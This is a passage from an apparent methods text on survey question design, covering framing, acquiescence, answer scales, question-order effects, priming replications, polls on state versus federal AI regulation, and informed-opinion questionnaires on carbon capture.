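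Another 155 students read the same programmes described in terms of deaths. Under the first, 400 people would die. Under the second, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of these students chose the certain programme.

Tversky and Kahneman explain this by supposing that people judge outcomes as changes from a starting point, and that each additional life counts for a little less than the one before. If the subjective value of a number of lives is its square root, saving 200 for certain is worth about 14 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth about 8, so people choose the certain option. When the outcomes are described as deaths, 400 certain deaths feel like a loss of 20 and a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths feels like a loss of about 16, so people choose the gamble.

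Critics have questioned whether the two versions give people the same information. David Mandel argued that many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", and "400 will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the certain programme is better than the gamble in the first version and worse in the second, so it is sensible to prefer different programmes. Either way, a researcher can reduce the problem by giving both halves of the outcome. For example, a question about a safety test for AI systems can state that the test catches nine out of ten dangerous systems and misses one.

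### Agree/disagree statements and counterarguments

Agree-disagree questions are easy to write, but some people tend to agree with whatever statement they hear, which survey researchers call acquiescence. Krosnick and Schuman report four experiments on whether Americans blamed crime on individuals or on social conditions. Some respondents were asked whether they agreed that individuals were more to blame, while others had to choose between the two. In February 1975, 56% of the first group agreed with the statement, but only 41% of the second chose individuals. Across the four experiments, the gap ranged from 12 to 24 percentage points.

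Satisficing probably explains part of this, since agreeing takes less effort than weighing two alternatives. Politeness may contribute too. But the two formats also differ in meaning. Someone who thinks individuals and social conditions are equally to blame can disagree with the statement but has no good answer when asked to choose between the two. Giving a third group the opposite statement, that social conditions are more to blame, would help separate these explanations. If most people agree with whichever statement they are given, acquiescence must account for a good part of the result.

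Some researchers mix statements for and against a position and average the answers. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) measures support for slowing AI with three statements on a seven-point scale. Two favour slowing it and the third opposes regulation that would do so, so the researchers reverse the scores for the third. Someone who answers 6 to all three scores 6, 6 and 2, an average of 4.7, which still looks like mild support. Acquiescence would cancel out only with equal numbers of statements on each side. The survey's scale on banning advanced AI has three statements that all favour a ban, so a respondent who again answered 6 to everything would score 6.

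A question with two explicit alternatives avoids most of this, but the writer has to decide how much to say for each. Adding "or oppose" to "would you favor" hardly changes the answers, but adding a reason to oppose does. In one experiment, 71% of Americans favoured requiring a police permit to buy a gun, compared with 67% when the question also asked whether such a law would interfere too much with citizens' rights. In four repetitions of the experiment, the added argument lowered support by 1 to 8 points. In similar experiments about compulsory union membership, a counterargument shifted answers by 6 to 12 points.

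Most Americans had presumably heard the argument about gun rights before, but on an unfamiliar issue, the question may be where people first meet the arguments. Kinder and Nelson (1990), in *Empirical Investigations of Opinion Frames and Survey Responses*, compared questions that included the rival arguments from public debate with versions without them. The arguments made it easier for people to express an opinion, but the opinions were generally no more stable and no more closely tied to people's other views. Fewer "don't know" answers therefore don't prove that a question with arguments measures firmer opinions.

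Stating a counterargument can still show whether people support a policy despite an obvious objection. Opponents of strict AI rules in the United States often argue that regulation would let China take the lead. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes a February 2026 survey that asked 1,741 registered voters to weigh this trade-off, and voters still chose rules. To measure how much the objection reduces support, the pollsters would also need a random group who never heard it.

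### The answer options

Respondents learn from the options as well as from the question. In a German study from 1985, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked how much television people watched each day. One group's options rose in half-hour steps from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other group's ran from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half ...". In the first group, 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the second.

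Few people know how long they watch television, so they estimate. Schwarz argued that respondents assume the researcher built the answer scale around normal behaviour, take the middle of it as average and place themselves accordingly. The same could happen in a survey about how often people use AI tools, especially if they are unsure whether a chatbot on a shopping site counts. Asking for a number instead of offering a scale avoids suggesting an average, though respondents will still be guessing.

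The numbers printed on a rating scale also affect the answers. In another experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, people rated their success in life on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% chose a number from 0 to 5. When it ran from −5 to 5, only 13% chose the equivalent numbers, from −5 to 0. A 0 at the bottom of the scale suggests an absence of success, while a −5 suggests failure, which fewer people wanted to report.

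Researchers also have to decide whether to offer a middle option. In February 1976, when asked only whether penalties for using marijuana should be stricter or less strict, about 10% of Americans volunteered that they should stay the same. When the question also offered "about the same as they are now", 23% chose it. Few people volunteer an answer the interviewer hasn't mentioned, so leaving out the status quo makes the public look more eager for change.

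Over the telephone, the order of the options can matter because people remember the last one best. A 1982 survey asked Americans whether the country's oil would run out in about 15 years or still be plentiful in 25. The share expecting it to run out was 15% when interviewers read that option first and 28% when they read it last. Randomizing the order prevents one option from always having the advantage, but it doesn't make individual answers more considered.

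### Do strong opinions resist wording?

Krosnick and Schuman found that researchers widely assumed wording matters most to people with weak opinions, but had rarely tested it. The polling expert Stanley Payne, for example, wrote in 1951 that people with strong convictions should give much the same answer however loaded the question. To test the assumption, Krosnick and Schuman brought together 27 of their own split-ballot experiments from national telephone surveys between 1974 and 1984. After each experimental question, respondents said how strongly they felt about the issue, how important it was to their vote or how certain they were.

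Some experiments had more than one measure of opinion strength, which gave 31 tests in all. The effect was larger among people with weaker opinions in 15 tests and among people with stronger opinions in 16. On average, the effect differed between the two groups by less than half a point. In the 1983 "forbid" and "allow" experiment, for instance, the wording changed answers by 17 points among people who were very certain and by 19 among those who found the issue difficult. In a repetition four months later, there was a gap of 22 points among people with intense feelings and none among the rest.

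The only consistent exception was the middle option. In the marijuana experiment, offering it drew an additional 23% of people without strong feelings, but only about 10% of people with strong feelings. This makes sense, because people who care little about an issue often have moderate views and are happy to leave things as they are.

A single experiment of this kind can easily mislead. Comparing two wordings within two groups divides the sample into four, so with 700 respondents, the effects in the two groups have to differ by about 20 points for researchers to have a good chance of detecting the difference. In an early experiment on how the order of questions affected views on abortion, the effect was 28 points among people who found the issue difficult and 10 among those who felt certain. Three repetitions and a similar experiment on trade found no reliable difference, and Krosnick and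 Schuman attributed the first result to chance. The combined evidence is much more precise. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 3 points on the average difference, which makes a large general effect unlikely.

Krosnick and Schuman considered several ways their measures could have hidden a link between how much people care about an issue and how much wording affects their answers. The follow-up questions are only moderately reliable, but they predict other things, such as who changes their mind over time or resists persuasion. People who don't care at all might ignore the wording, so that only those in between respond to it, but the experiments with finer scales showed no such pattern. Krosnick and Schuman concluded that different wording effects work in different ways, so there is little reason to expect one trait to protect people from all of them.

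Other evidence supports the common belief more. Hippler and Schwarz asked about using salt to melt snow on the streets, and found the difference between "forbid" and "allow" mainly among people who were indifferent to the issue. Lavine, Huff and colleagues (1998), in *The Moderating Influence of Attitude Strength on the Susceptibility to Context Effects*, measured attitude strength in several ways three weeks before one of their experiments on question order, so the experiment could not affect those measures. They found larger effects among people with weak attitudes. Tourangeau's work on question order suggests that the important factor is mixed feelings, which people can have even about something they consider very important.

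Krosnick and Schuman's experiments dealt with issues such as abortion, gun control and the Vietnam War, on which even a weak opinion usually has some basis, so they don't show what happens on topics people have never considered. Krosnick and Schuman do cite an earlier study by Seymour Sudman and a colleague, which found that option order had slightly larger effects on issues respondents had never heard or read about than on issues they had already made up their minds about. Researchers should therefore expect wording to matter at least as much on unfamiliar topics as on familiar ones, and they can't remove the problem by keeping only the respondents who claim to be sure.

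### Who should regulate AI?

In November 2025, two organisations published polls on whether the US federal government should override state laws on AI (preemption). Each found a majority for the side it favoured. Morning Consult carried out the *National Tracking Poll* (2025) for TechNet, a technology industry group. The poll asked 1,978 registered voters to choose between "a single national development policy around artificial intelligence" and "50 individual states mandating their own development policies". The national policy won by 71% to 29%.

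The Institute for Family Studies, which opposes federal preemption of state AI regulations, worked with YouGov to survey voters (*Poll*; *New Poll Shows Americans Overwhelmingly Oppose Federal Preemption of State AI Regulations*, 21 November 2025). Voters were asked whether they supported using a military spending bill to pass a provision that would "block states from regulating artificial intelligence". Of those surveyed, 19% supported this, 57% opposed it and 24% were unsure.

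The wording that mattered most was probably "a single national development policy" and "block states from regulating". The first phrase suggests order but leaves out what would happen to existing state laws, while the second describes taking away a power and mentions no national rules to replace it. The whole reversal can't be attributed to these words, because the questions differed in other ways. Some people may have objected to putting the provision in a military bill, and TechNet's question had no "don't know" option, although 19% chose that option when another question in the survey asked whether a national standard was important.

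The two majorities are also compatible. If both percentages are right for the same population, at least 28% of voters prefer a single national policy and also oppose the provision. They may want Congress to write rules before it stops the states from doing so. In Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban*, 73% of voters wanted both the states and the federal government to regulate AI, an option that TechNet's question did not include.

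The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports a question with more finely graded answers. Half of voters would let states act until Congress passes federal rules, 20% would let states set their own rules indefinitely, and 16% would bar states from regulating AI. The institute adds the first two groups and concludes that 70% want states to keep some authority. One could equally add the first and third and conclude that about two-thirds would accept federal rules in place of state ones, so a poll's summary can mislead even when the question is fair.

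TechNet's summary reports that 68% think state and local authorities should not set security standards for AI, but the statement respondents agreed with referred to "national security standards", which few people would expect a city council to set. It also included the claim that these authorities may lack the necessary knowledge, so respondents could not accept one claim and reject the other.

The survey included a small wording experiment. About half of the sample were asked whether they agreed that "individual states" should not control the development of AI products for the rest of the country. For the other half, the statement referred to "large states like California or Texas" instead. Agreement was 64% with the first wording and 60% with the second, while disagreement rose from 17% to 23%, more than chance would easily explain if the halves were random. Some Californians and Texans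 may have objected to their states being named. A majority agreed with both versions, as might be expected when they describe the same policy.

### Testing a wording

The polls would have been more informative if one organisation had randomly assigned each respondent in a single sample to one of the two questions. Varying one feature at a time would be better still, for example by keeping the phrase "block states" in every version and mentioning the military bill in only half. If support stayed the same, the bill could not be the explanation.

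Before running such an experiment, researchers should decide what size of difference would change their conclusions and calculate how many people they need to find it. A common formula for comparing two percentages is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of people who answer each version, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving a particular answer, written as proportions. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 corresponds to an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% power). For shares of 45% and 55%, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.495 / 0.01, or about 390 people per version.

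Detecting a difference half as large takes roughly four times as many people. Detecting 5 points takes about 1,570 people per version, and 3 points takes about 4,350. With 2,100 people per version, a true difference of 3 points has an even chance of being detected. Samples also need to be larger when researchers give some respondents much more weight than others. Testing whether the effect of wording differs by 10 points between two equal-sized groups takes roughly 3,100 people in total, four times as many as detecting a 10-point effect in the whole sample.

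Experiments measure how much wording changes answers, while cognitive interviews help researchers learn how people understand the question. In these interviews, a small number of people answer the draft question and explain what they took it to mean. The interviewer may ask them to think aloud as they answer, or follow up with prompts such as "What does 'development policy' mean to you here?" and "What did you think would happen to the laws your state already has?" If several people think that a development policy means government funding for AI companies, the question needs rewriting before researchers pay for a large sample.

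Even familiar words can mean different things to different respondents. Smith describes research by Joan Fee in which Americans variously understood "big government" as the welfare state, big business, federal control or bureaucracy. In his own research, Smith found four meanings of "confidence" in an institution.

A dozen or so interviews often expose the worst misunderstandings, but they cannot show how common each one is. Interviews also make people think harder than they would in a normal survey. Someone who guessed at an answer may invent a sensible reason for it when asked, so it is better for interviewers to ask what the person thought the words meant than why they chose the answer. Researchers can then revise the question, test the new version with a few more people and compare the remaining wordings in a split-ballot experiment.

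Sometimes two wordings both pass the interviews but still give different results. Researchers should publish both questions in full with their results, and say which conclusions hold under both wordings. If 45% support a policy under one wording and 60% under the other, reporting 52% support is misleading because neither question produced that figure. Claiming majority support is also misleading, because only one wording shows it. When the wordings describe different policies, the difference in results may be the most useful finding, as with voters who want national rules on AI but don't want Congress to stop the states from acting.

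A change in wording may shift the totals but leave comparisons between groups largely unchanged. In the experiment by Silber and colleagues, countries came out in much the same order of tolerance whether or not the question included the word "freedom", with a correlation of 0.90 between the two sets of results. But wording can also reverse a comparison, so researchers have to check each time. In 1986, Rasinski found that 26% of women and 19% of men wanted higher spending on "welfare". When the question was about "assistance to the poor", the figures were 53% of women and 62% of men.

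## Question order and priming

The same question can get different answers depending on the questions before it. By 1982, researchers had run nearly 50 studies of these context effects, most of them split-ballot experiments, but still could not predict when one would appear. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, thought this was partly because researchers kept collecting examples without testing explanations. It was especially puzzling that earlier questions sometimes pulled answers one way and sometimes the other.

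### Assimilation and contrast

An earlier topic can move the next judgment towards it, which psychologists call assimilation, or away from it, which they call contrast. Schwarz and Bless (2007), in *Mental Construal Processes*, explain both effects with the inclusion/exclusion model. To judge something, people form a temporary picture of it from whatever comes to mind. If they include the earlier topic in that picture, their judgment moves towards the topic. If they leave it out, they may use it as a standard of comparison, and their judgment moves away from it.

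Schwarz and Bless (1992) produced both effects at once in *Scandals and the public's trust in politicians*. Some of their 32 students first named politicians who had been involved in a scandal. All 32 then rated the trustworthiness of politicians in general and of three particular politicians. Recalling the scandals lowered trust in politicians in general but raised trust in the three. A disgraced minister is one of the politicians covered by the general question, so thinking of him lowers that rating. When people rate a different politician, they compare that person with him, which makes the person seem more honest.

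Thirty-two students is a very small sample, but *Reducing context effects by adding context information* reports the same pattern among 125. Both effects were weaker when the students also had other politicians in mind. Simple averaging would explain why the effect on the general judgment was weaker. Suppose someone thinks of three politicians and rates their honesty 4, 5 and 6 out of 10, an average of 5. Adding a disgraced politician rated 1 lowers the average to 4. If the person had thought of six politicians with an average of 5, the same addition would lower it only to about 4.4.

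Thinking about the same politician can also raise or lower people's ratings of his party. *Context effects in political judgement* reports two experiments, with 146 and 32 German students, in which some students did a task involving a highly respected politician before rating his party. The task raised the party's rating when it led them to think of him as part of the party, and lowered it when it led them to set him apart. Students who did neither version gave ratings in between.

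### The reporters experiment

The best-known order effect comes from the Cold War survey described earlier, which Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley published in 1950. Americans' support for admitting communist reporters rose from 37% to 73% when the question came after one about whether Russia should admit American reporters. The usual explanation is that people who have just said Russia should admit their reporters feel they ought to offer the same.

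Schuman and Presser repeated the experiment about three decades later with some 340 people. The counts that Smith published imply the following results. (His table seems to have the column headings the wrong way round, so the headings here follow his text.)

| | Russian reporters asked about first | American reporters asked about first |
|---|---|---|
| Would admit Russian reporters | 57% | 76% |
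| Think Russia should admit American reporters | 66% | 83% |
| Gave the same answer to both | 90% | 88% |

The effect works both ways. People who had just refused to admit Russian reporters were less likely to demand access for American ones. About nine in ten people gave the same answer for both countries in either order, and the first question mostly determined whether that answer was yes or no. Only about 9% wanted access for American reporters while refusing it to Russian ones, whichever question came first.

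This suggests that the effect comes more from people applying a principle of fairness once they notice the parallel than from confusion. A similar effect appeared in the 1982 General Social Survey with a proposal for a year of compulsory national service. When the question about young men came first, 43% strongly favoured service for them, compared with 33% when the question about young women came first.

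### General questions after specific ones

People who have just answered a question about one part of a subject may be unsure whether a general question that follows still includes that part. Schuman and Presser asked Americans whether they approved of abortion when the child would have a birth defect and when a woman simply wanted no more children. They treated the question about wanting no more children as the general one. Of those asked this question first, 61% approved, compared with 48% of those asked it after the question about birth defects. More than 80% approved of abortion for birth defects in both orders.

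Schuman and Presser's main explanation was subtraction: people who had already approved of abortion for birth defects took the general question to be about all other cases. Smith objected that approval on the general question fell just as much among people who opposed abortion for birth defects, from 19% to 6%, although they had nothing to subtract. He suggested that the earlier question changes what the general one means. The general question may bring all sorts of hardships to mind when it comes first, but it seems to be about women with no special reason for an abortion when it comes second. However, those percentages represent only 10 of 52 people and 3 of 47, which is too few to rule out subtraction.

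If people leave an unpopular specific case out of a general judgment because they have just been asked about it, the general judgment should be more favourable. Graham Kalton found that people rated driving standards in general more favourably just after a question about young drivers. Smith proposed checking whether they had left young drivers out by asking them afterwards which drivers they had been thinking of.

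When people include a specific judgment in a more general one, asking about the specific one first can move the general answer toward it. In the 1980 General Social Survey, 42% of married people called themselves very happy just after rating their marriage, compared with 34% when the question about general happiness came first. Most of the increase was among people who were very happily married. But a similar experiment by Schuman and Presser gave a conflicting result, so researchers can't assume that asking about marriage first will always have this effect.

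Schwarz (1993) points out in *Judgement in a Social Context* that people in ordinary conversation try not to repeat what the listener already knows. So someone who has just described their marriage could reasonably take "How are things altogether?" as a question about the rest of their life. A researcher can remove the ambiguity by adding "including your marriage" or "apart from your marriage" to the question.

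### Earlier questions as clues

On an obscure topic, respondents may need the earlier questions to work out what they are being asked about. Schwarz describes an experiment in which German students gave their attitude to an "educational contribution", a term the researchers never explained. Some had first estimated average tuition fees at American universities, which would have seemed high in Germany, where university was free. Others had first estimated how much money the Swedish government gives each student.

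The German students who had thought about Swedish grants were more favourable to the contribution. When asked what they thought it was, both groups gave definitions that matched the earlier question, so they had given opinions about two different policies, one that would pay them and one that would cost them money. These definitions are more direct evidence of how people interpreted the question than the answers in the Monetary Control Bill experiment, from which researchers inferred that people had linked the bill to inflation.

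Schwarz thinks respondents are sensible to use the context this way, because people normally ask about things that exist and stick to the subject. He cites an experiment in which observers heard someone ask another person, "What would you do to liven things up at a party?" They took the question as a sign that the other person was outgoing, unless they knew the questioner had drawn it from a fishbowl. Telling respondents that the next questions are about an unrelated subject might weaken misleading clues in the same way.

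Earlier questions can also supply facts. Smith's example is a survey that asks "Did you know that 50,000 Americans die each year because of drunk drivers?" and then asks about tougher penalties. Most people already have some opinion of drunk driving, so the first question may only remind them of it. A similar question about an unfamiliar topic could give them the only fact they know about it.

### Anchoring

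When people estimate a number they don't know, their answers move towards a number they have just seen. This is called anchoring, and it can happen even when the number they saw is plainly arbitrary. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65 while participants watched. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then asked participants to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw the wheel stop at 10 and 45% among those who saw it stop at 65.

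One explanation is that people start from the anchor and adjust too little, as Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers seemed to do with the size of a prize. Another is that people take the number as a hint. Doing so is reasonable when a researcher supplies the number, but this explanation hardly accounts for the effect of a number spun on a wheel. Both explanations imply that the anchor should have less effect on people who know the answer.

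A questionnaire can unintentionally introduce an anchor. If one question asks whether people would pay $200 a year for cleaner rivers, their answers to a later question, "What is the most you would pay?", will probably be closer to $200. Asking the open question first avoids this.

### Which effects replicate

Question-order effects depend on people thinking about one topic and then another. In the 2000s and 2010s, some psychologists made the much stronger claim that incidental cues, which people barely notice or see no reason to connect with the task, change what they believe and do. Researchers often call both "priming", so readers can easily mistake evidence about one for evidence about the other.

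Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, tested question-order and priming effects on the same people. Their project, known as Many Labs, tried to replicate thirteen psychological findings in 36 samples with a total of 6,344 participants. In the flag experiment, people estimated the time of day in four photographs. For half of the participants, two of the photographs included an American flag. Everyone then answered eight questions on issues such as abortion and gun control. The original paper had reported that the flag made people more conservative and that one exposure shifted support towards the Republicans for up to eight months.

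In the money experiment, some participants filled in a form with a faint picture of $100 bills in the background, while others saw a blurred version. They then said how much they approved of the existing social system. In the original study, those who saw the money had expressed more approval.

Klein and colleagues report effects as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. If d is 0.5, the average person in one group scores higher than about 69% of the other group, compared with 50% if d is zero.

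| Effect | d in the original study | d in Many Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring (four questions) | 0.93 | 1.17 to 2.42 |
| "Forbid" or "allow" | 0.65 | 1.96 |
| Gains or losses | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| Answer scale for hours of television | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Order of the reporters questions | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Flag in photographs | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Money in the background | 0.80 | −0.02 |

Ten of the thirteen findings clearly replicated, including every survey effect in the table. The effect of imagining a conversation with a Muslim stranger, which makes people more willing to have one, shrank from 0.86 to 0.13. The flag and money effects disappeared, and the 99% confidence intervals rule out a flag effect larger than 0.10 and a money effect larger than 0.04. The original estimates were very imprecise, with a 95% interval for the flag study, for example, of 0.01 to 0.99.

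Two figures in the table should be read with caution. A d of 1.96 for "forbid" and "allow" implies a gap of at least 65 percentage points, more than three times what national surveys found. The analysis may have compared "yes" answers to the two questions, even though "yes" means opposite things in them. The 0.16 for the original reporters experiment is also odd, since a rise from 37% to 73% is about 0.8 on this scale. Schuman and Presser's repetition is about 0.4, so the effect has probably shrunk over the years. The comparison is loose because the American version of the Many Labs question was about North Korea and the participants were mostly students and people recruited online.

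A d of 0.30 means a gap of about 15 percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. Detecting a gap of that size reliably takes around 340 people, and all but four of the 36 samples had fewer than 200. This helps explain why the reporters effect was statistically significant in only 13 of them. A single laboratory running the experiment would probably have reported a failure to replicate. The flag and money results are convincing because the pooled samples were much larger.

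The anchoring results are impressive, but they don't show that any number can shift people's estimates. Klein and colleagues used anchors that were clearly too high or too low for quantities such as the height of Mount Everest and the population of Chicago, and participants could take them as hints. The size of the effect varied between samples, perhaps because participants in some samples knew more about these quantities. For most of the thirteen findings, it made little difference whether people took part in the United States or elsewhere, or in a laboratory or online.

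Later work on incidental cues has been just as discouraging. In 2018, Michael O'Donnell and colleagues published a *Registered Replication Report* on an experiment in which people who had imagined a professor did better on a trivia quiz than those who had imagined football hooligans. The difference was 13 percentage points in the original experiment and 0.14 points in the replication, which included 4,493 participants across 23 laboratories.

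These failures don't disprove every priming effect, but they suggest that survey researchers needn't worry much about incidental cues such as a flag in the room. Earlier questions are a more serious concern, because respondents have to read them, think about them and commit to an answer.

### Choosing an order

Putting a question about an unfamiliar topic first keeps the other questions from giving respondents clues, and this is usually the best choice when a survey has only one such question. Respondents still get some context from the introduction, which tells them what the survey is about. An item to be rated also tends to get its highest or lowest average rating when it comes first in a list, since people have nothing to compare it with.

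Which question comes first matters less on paper or on a scrolling web page, where people can read ahead and change their answers. Schwarz, Strack and colleagues (1990) conclude in *The impact of administration mode* that the way researchers administer a survey affects whether order effects appear. Showing one question per screen, with no way to go back, ensures that people answer in the planned order.

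If a survey has several questions on unfamiliar topics, they can't all come first. Many researchers randomise the order, which treats the questions equally but leaves much of the context effect in the results. If a share p of people say yes when a question comes first, and that share changes by s when a related question precedes it, the expected result for two questions in random order is p + s/2, because each comes second half of the time. In Schuman and Presser's experiment, this gives about 67% support for admitting Russian reporters, halfway between the 57% and 76% found in the two orders. Neither order produced that average, and a larger sample would estimate it more precisely without removing the context effect.

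Randomising can help even less with more questions. If any one of the related questions is enough to cause the shift, a question escapes it only when it comes first. With k questions in random order, the expected result is:

p + s × (k − 1)/k

With five questions, 80% of the shift remains. The effects cancel out only if some earlier questions raise support exactly as much as others lower it, and there is no general reason to expect that. The effects can also differ between people. In the General Social Survey, asking six questions about feeling powerless and left out lowered confidence in major companies from 33% to 10% among people who agreed with three of the six. Confidence seemed to rise among people who agreed with none, although that group was small.

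Randomising question order is still worth doing because researchers can measure the order effect by comparing people who saw different orders, as long as they record each person's order. They can also analyse only the people who saw a question first. Klein and colleagues did this to check whether the other experiments had interfered with the flag and money results. Both effects were still absent, but this analysis used only about a tenth of the participants.

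Buffer items, which are unrelated questions placed between two related ones, do not reliably prevent order effects. Smith cites two studies in which order effects persisted despite several intervening questions. The experiment with 125 students suggests that questions which bring other relevant examples to mind would weaken the effect more. But those examples also create a context, so the researcher's choice of examples partly determines the answer.

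The surest way to stop two questions from influencing each other is to ask them of separate random samples. This takes twice as many people and cannot show how one person's answers are related. Using separate samples can also change the conclusion. In the answers Schuman and Presser's respondents gave to whichever question they heard first, support was 25 points higher for American reporters than for Russian ones. When each respondent's answers to both questions were compared, the gap was less than 10 points in either order. Separate samples are better for finding out what people say when nothing prompts a comparison, while asking both questions shows what they say after noticing the comparison.

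When a survey will be repeated, keeping the question order the same matters more than choosing the best order. Between the two reporters experiments, support for admitting communist reporters rose by 20 points among people who were asked about them first, but by only 3 points among people who were asked about them second.

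## Giving respondents information before asking

Researchers can explain a topic before asking about it, rather than leaving respondents to pick up clues from earlier questions. If they don't, many answers will be guesses based on the topic's name. But an explanation leaves respondents knowing more about the topic than almost anyone else, so their answers no longer represent the views of the general public.

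Respondents who are given information about an unfamiliar topic may know only what the researchers chose to tell them. Van der Salm, van Knippenberg and Daamen (1997), in *A critical test of the choice questionnaire for collecting informed public opinions*, found that respondents who received different information made significantly different choices between policies. This supported the choice questionnaire as a method, because it showed that people use the information it gives them. It also means that whoever selects the information can influence the result.

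Whether to give respondents information before asking depends on the purpose of the survey. A party planning next month's campaign needs to know what people think now, however little they know. A ministry deciding whether to fund a technology that will take twenty years to build has more use for a forecast of what people will think once they have heard about it.

### Uninformed opinions on carbon capture

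Carbon capture and storage (CCS) means trapping the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and burying it. In December 2004, most people in the Netherlands did not know what the term meant. Daamen, de Best-Waldhober and colleagues (2009), in *Pseudo-opinions on CCS technologies*, asked 327 Dutch people about six ways of doing it. Respondents said whether they had heard of each one, then graded it from 1 to 10 or chose "no opinion".

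For each technology, between 40% and 56% of the sample graded it despite saying they had never heard of it. Many also lacked background knowledge. When asked what carbon dioxide was, 38% did not pick "a greenhouse gas" from a list, and 76% did not know what "CO2 capture, transport and storage" meant.

The same people graded the technologies again about twelve minutes later. The correlation between the two grades was around 0.35, so the first grade predicted only about 12% of the variation in the second (0.35 squared). Daamen and colleagues call such grades "totally worthless" for predicting future public opinion.

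That judgment is probably too harsh. Between the two gradings, respondents read that each technology could cut Dutch emissions by 20%, and some may have changed their grades for that reason. This would lower the correlation if the information affected some respondents more than others, but not if it raised every grade equally. Some of the grades were also constructed preferences, since anyone who reads "large modern coal fired power stations" can react to coal.

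In a second survey, 300 people graded the six technologies twice but did an unrelated, slightly annoying task in between instead of reading about emissions. Average grades for four of the technologies fell slightly, which the researchers attribute to a worse mood. But everyone did the task, so boredom or answering twice could explain the drop equally well.

### Descriptions, arguments and facts

The simplest remedy is a short neutral description, which saves respondents from guessing what a word means. In *The Future of Nanotechnology Risk Perceptions*, Kahan, Braman and colleagues (2008) told American respondents in two sentences that nanotechnology means making things at the scale of atoms, and that the resulting materials often behave very differently from ordinary ones. But it is hard to write a description that favours neither side, since "very different" properties may excite one reader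 and worry another.

Researchers can also give respondents arguments for and against a proposal. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing arguments in experiments on issues such as limits on urban growth. A strong argument heard alone moved opinion towards its side, while strong arguments on opposite sides tended to cancel out. A weak argument did little to offset a strong one, even when people heard it repeatedly. Giving each side the same number of arguments therefore doesn't guarantee balance. To choose arguments of similar strength, researchers can first ask a separate group to rate how convincing each one is.

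Chong and Druckman later found that when people heard the two sides of an issue weeks apart, most gave more weight to the side they heard last. A questionnaire that presents both sides together avoids much of this effect, and researchers can randomise which side comes first.

Researchers use randomised information experiments to measure how much a particular fact affects people's opinions. Typically, respondents first estimate some quantity, such as the share of their country's electricity that comes from gas. The researchers then tell a random half the true figure, ask everyone's opinion on a related policy, and compare the two halves' answers. The economists Ingar Haaland, Christopher Roth and Johannes Wohlfart have written a guide to these experiments.

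If respondents also estimate the quantity again, researchers can calculate how far they accepted the figure:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × figure given

Here w is 0 for someone who ignores the figure and 1 for someone who accepts it completely. If a person guesses 40%, learns that the figure is 20% and then says 28%, w is 0.6. When the information doesn't change opinions on the policy, w can help explain why. A w near 0 suggests that people didn't notice or believe the figure, while a w near 1 suggests that they believed it but thought it irrelevant to the policy. Some of the movement toward the figure may also be anchoring, which can occur even when people don't believe it.

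### The information-choice questionnaire

A single fact is not enough for people to choose between complicated policies. Dutch researchers developed the information-choice questionnaire in the 1980s for choices between ways of generating electricity. It gives respondents the main consequences of each option and helps them to weigh these up. De Best-Waldhober, Daamen and Faaij (2009), in *Informed Public Opinions on CO2-Capture and Storage Technologies*, used it to ask 995 Dutch people about the same six technologies as in the uninformed surveys:

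1. Three experts defined the choice, which was how best to cut Dutch CO2 emissions by 20% by 2030, and picked six technologies that could each do so.
2. The researchers interviewed fourteen experts from different institutions about the consequences of each technology, and seven experts checked the resulting document.
3. Experts put the information into plain language, and another group agreed on which minor consequences to leave out. The researchers tested the text on 23 teenagers with little education and 100 ordinary citizens.
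4. Respondents read about each technology and rated each consequence from −9 (a very big disadvantage) to +9 (a very big advantage).
5. They then graded the technologies from 1 to 10, chose the one they preferred and said which they found unacceptable.

One option was to generate electricity from natural gas in hundreds of small fuel cells. On average, respondents gave +6.5 to its effect on global warming and +6.1 to its effect on acid rain. They gave −3.9 to the higher price, −3.2 to relying on imported gas and about −2.5 each to laying new power lines and CO2 pipes. The averages for all nine items, including three smaller ones, add up to +3.6. The fuel cells received a grade of 6.5, the highest of the six technologies.

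Researchers can use these totals to check whether people's choices follow from their own ratings. Van Knippenberg and Daamen (1996) did this in *Providing Information in Public Opinion Surveys* with 991 Dutch people who chose among ten permitted pairs of energy policies. About half chose the pair with their own highest total, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The share was 55% among the most educated and 46% among the least educated. However, respondents saw the totals for each option before choosing, which may have encouraged them to be consistent.

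Two months later, 202 of them made the same choice again without the information. The least educated changed an average of 1.13 of their two policies, the middle group 0.77 and the most educated 0.51. Someone who picked a permitted pair at random both times would change about 1.24, so the least educated chose barely more consistently than chance. Van Knippenberg and Daamen point out that educated people may have more stable preferences anyway. The study had no uninformed group for comparison, so we can't tell how much stability the information added.

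The grades for carbon capture also raise doubts about how much a long questionnaire adds. The first two columns below show the grades the 327 uninformed respondents gave before and after reading the short text about emissions. The third shows the grades from the 995 people who completed the information-choice questionnaire.

| Technology, with CO2 storage | Before any text | After the short text | After the full questionnaire |
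|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired power stations | 5.72 | 6.22 | 6.23 |
| Fuel cells running on natural gas | 6.08 | 6.38 | 6.51 |
| Hydrogen from coal | 5.83 | 6.37 | 6.27 |
| Hydrogen from natural gas, large plants | 6.23 | 6.50 | 6.35 |
| Methane recovered from coal beds | 5.61 | 6.45 | 5.94 |
| Hydrogen from natural gas, for vehicles | 6.11 | 6.22 | 6.46 |

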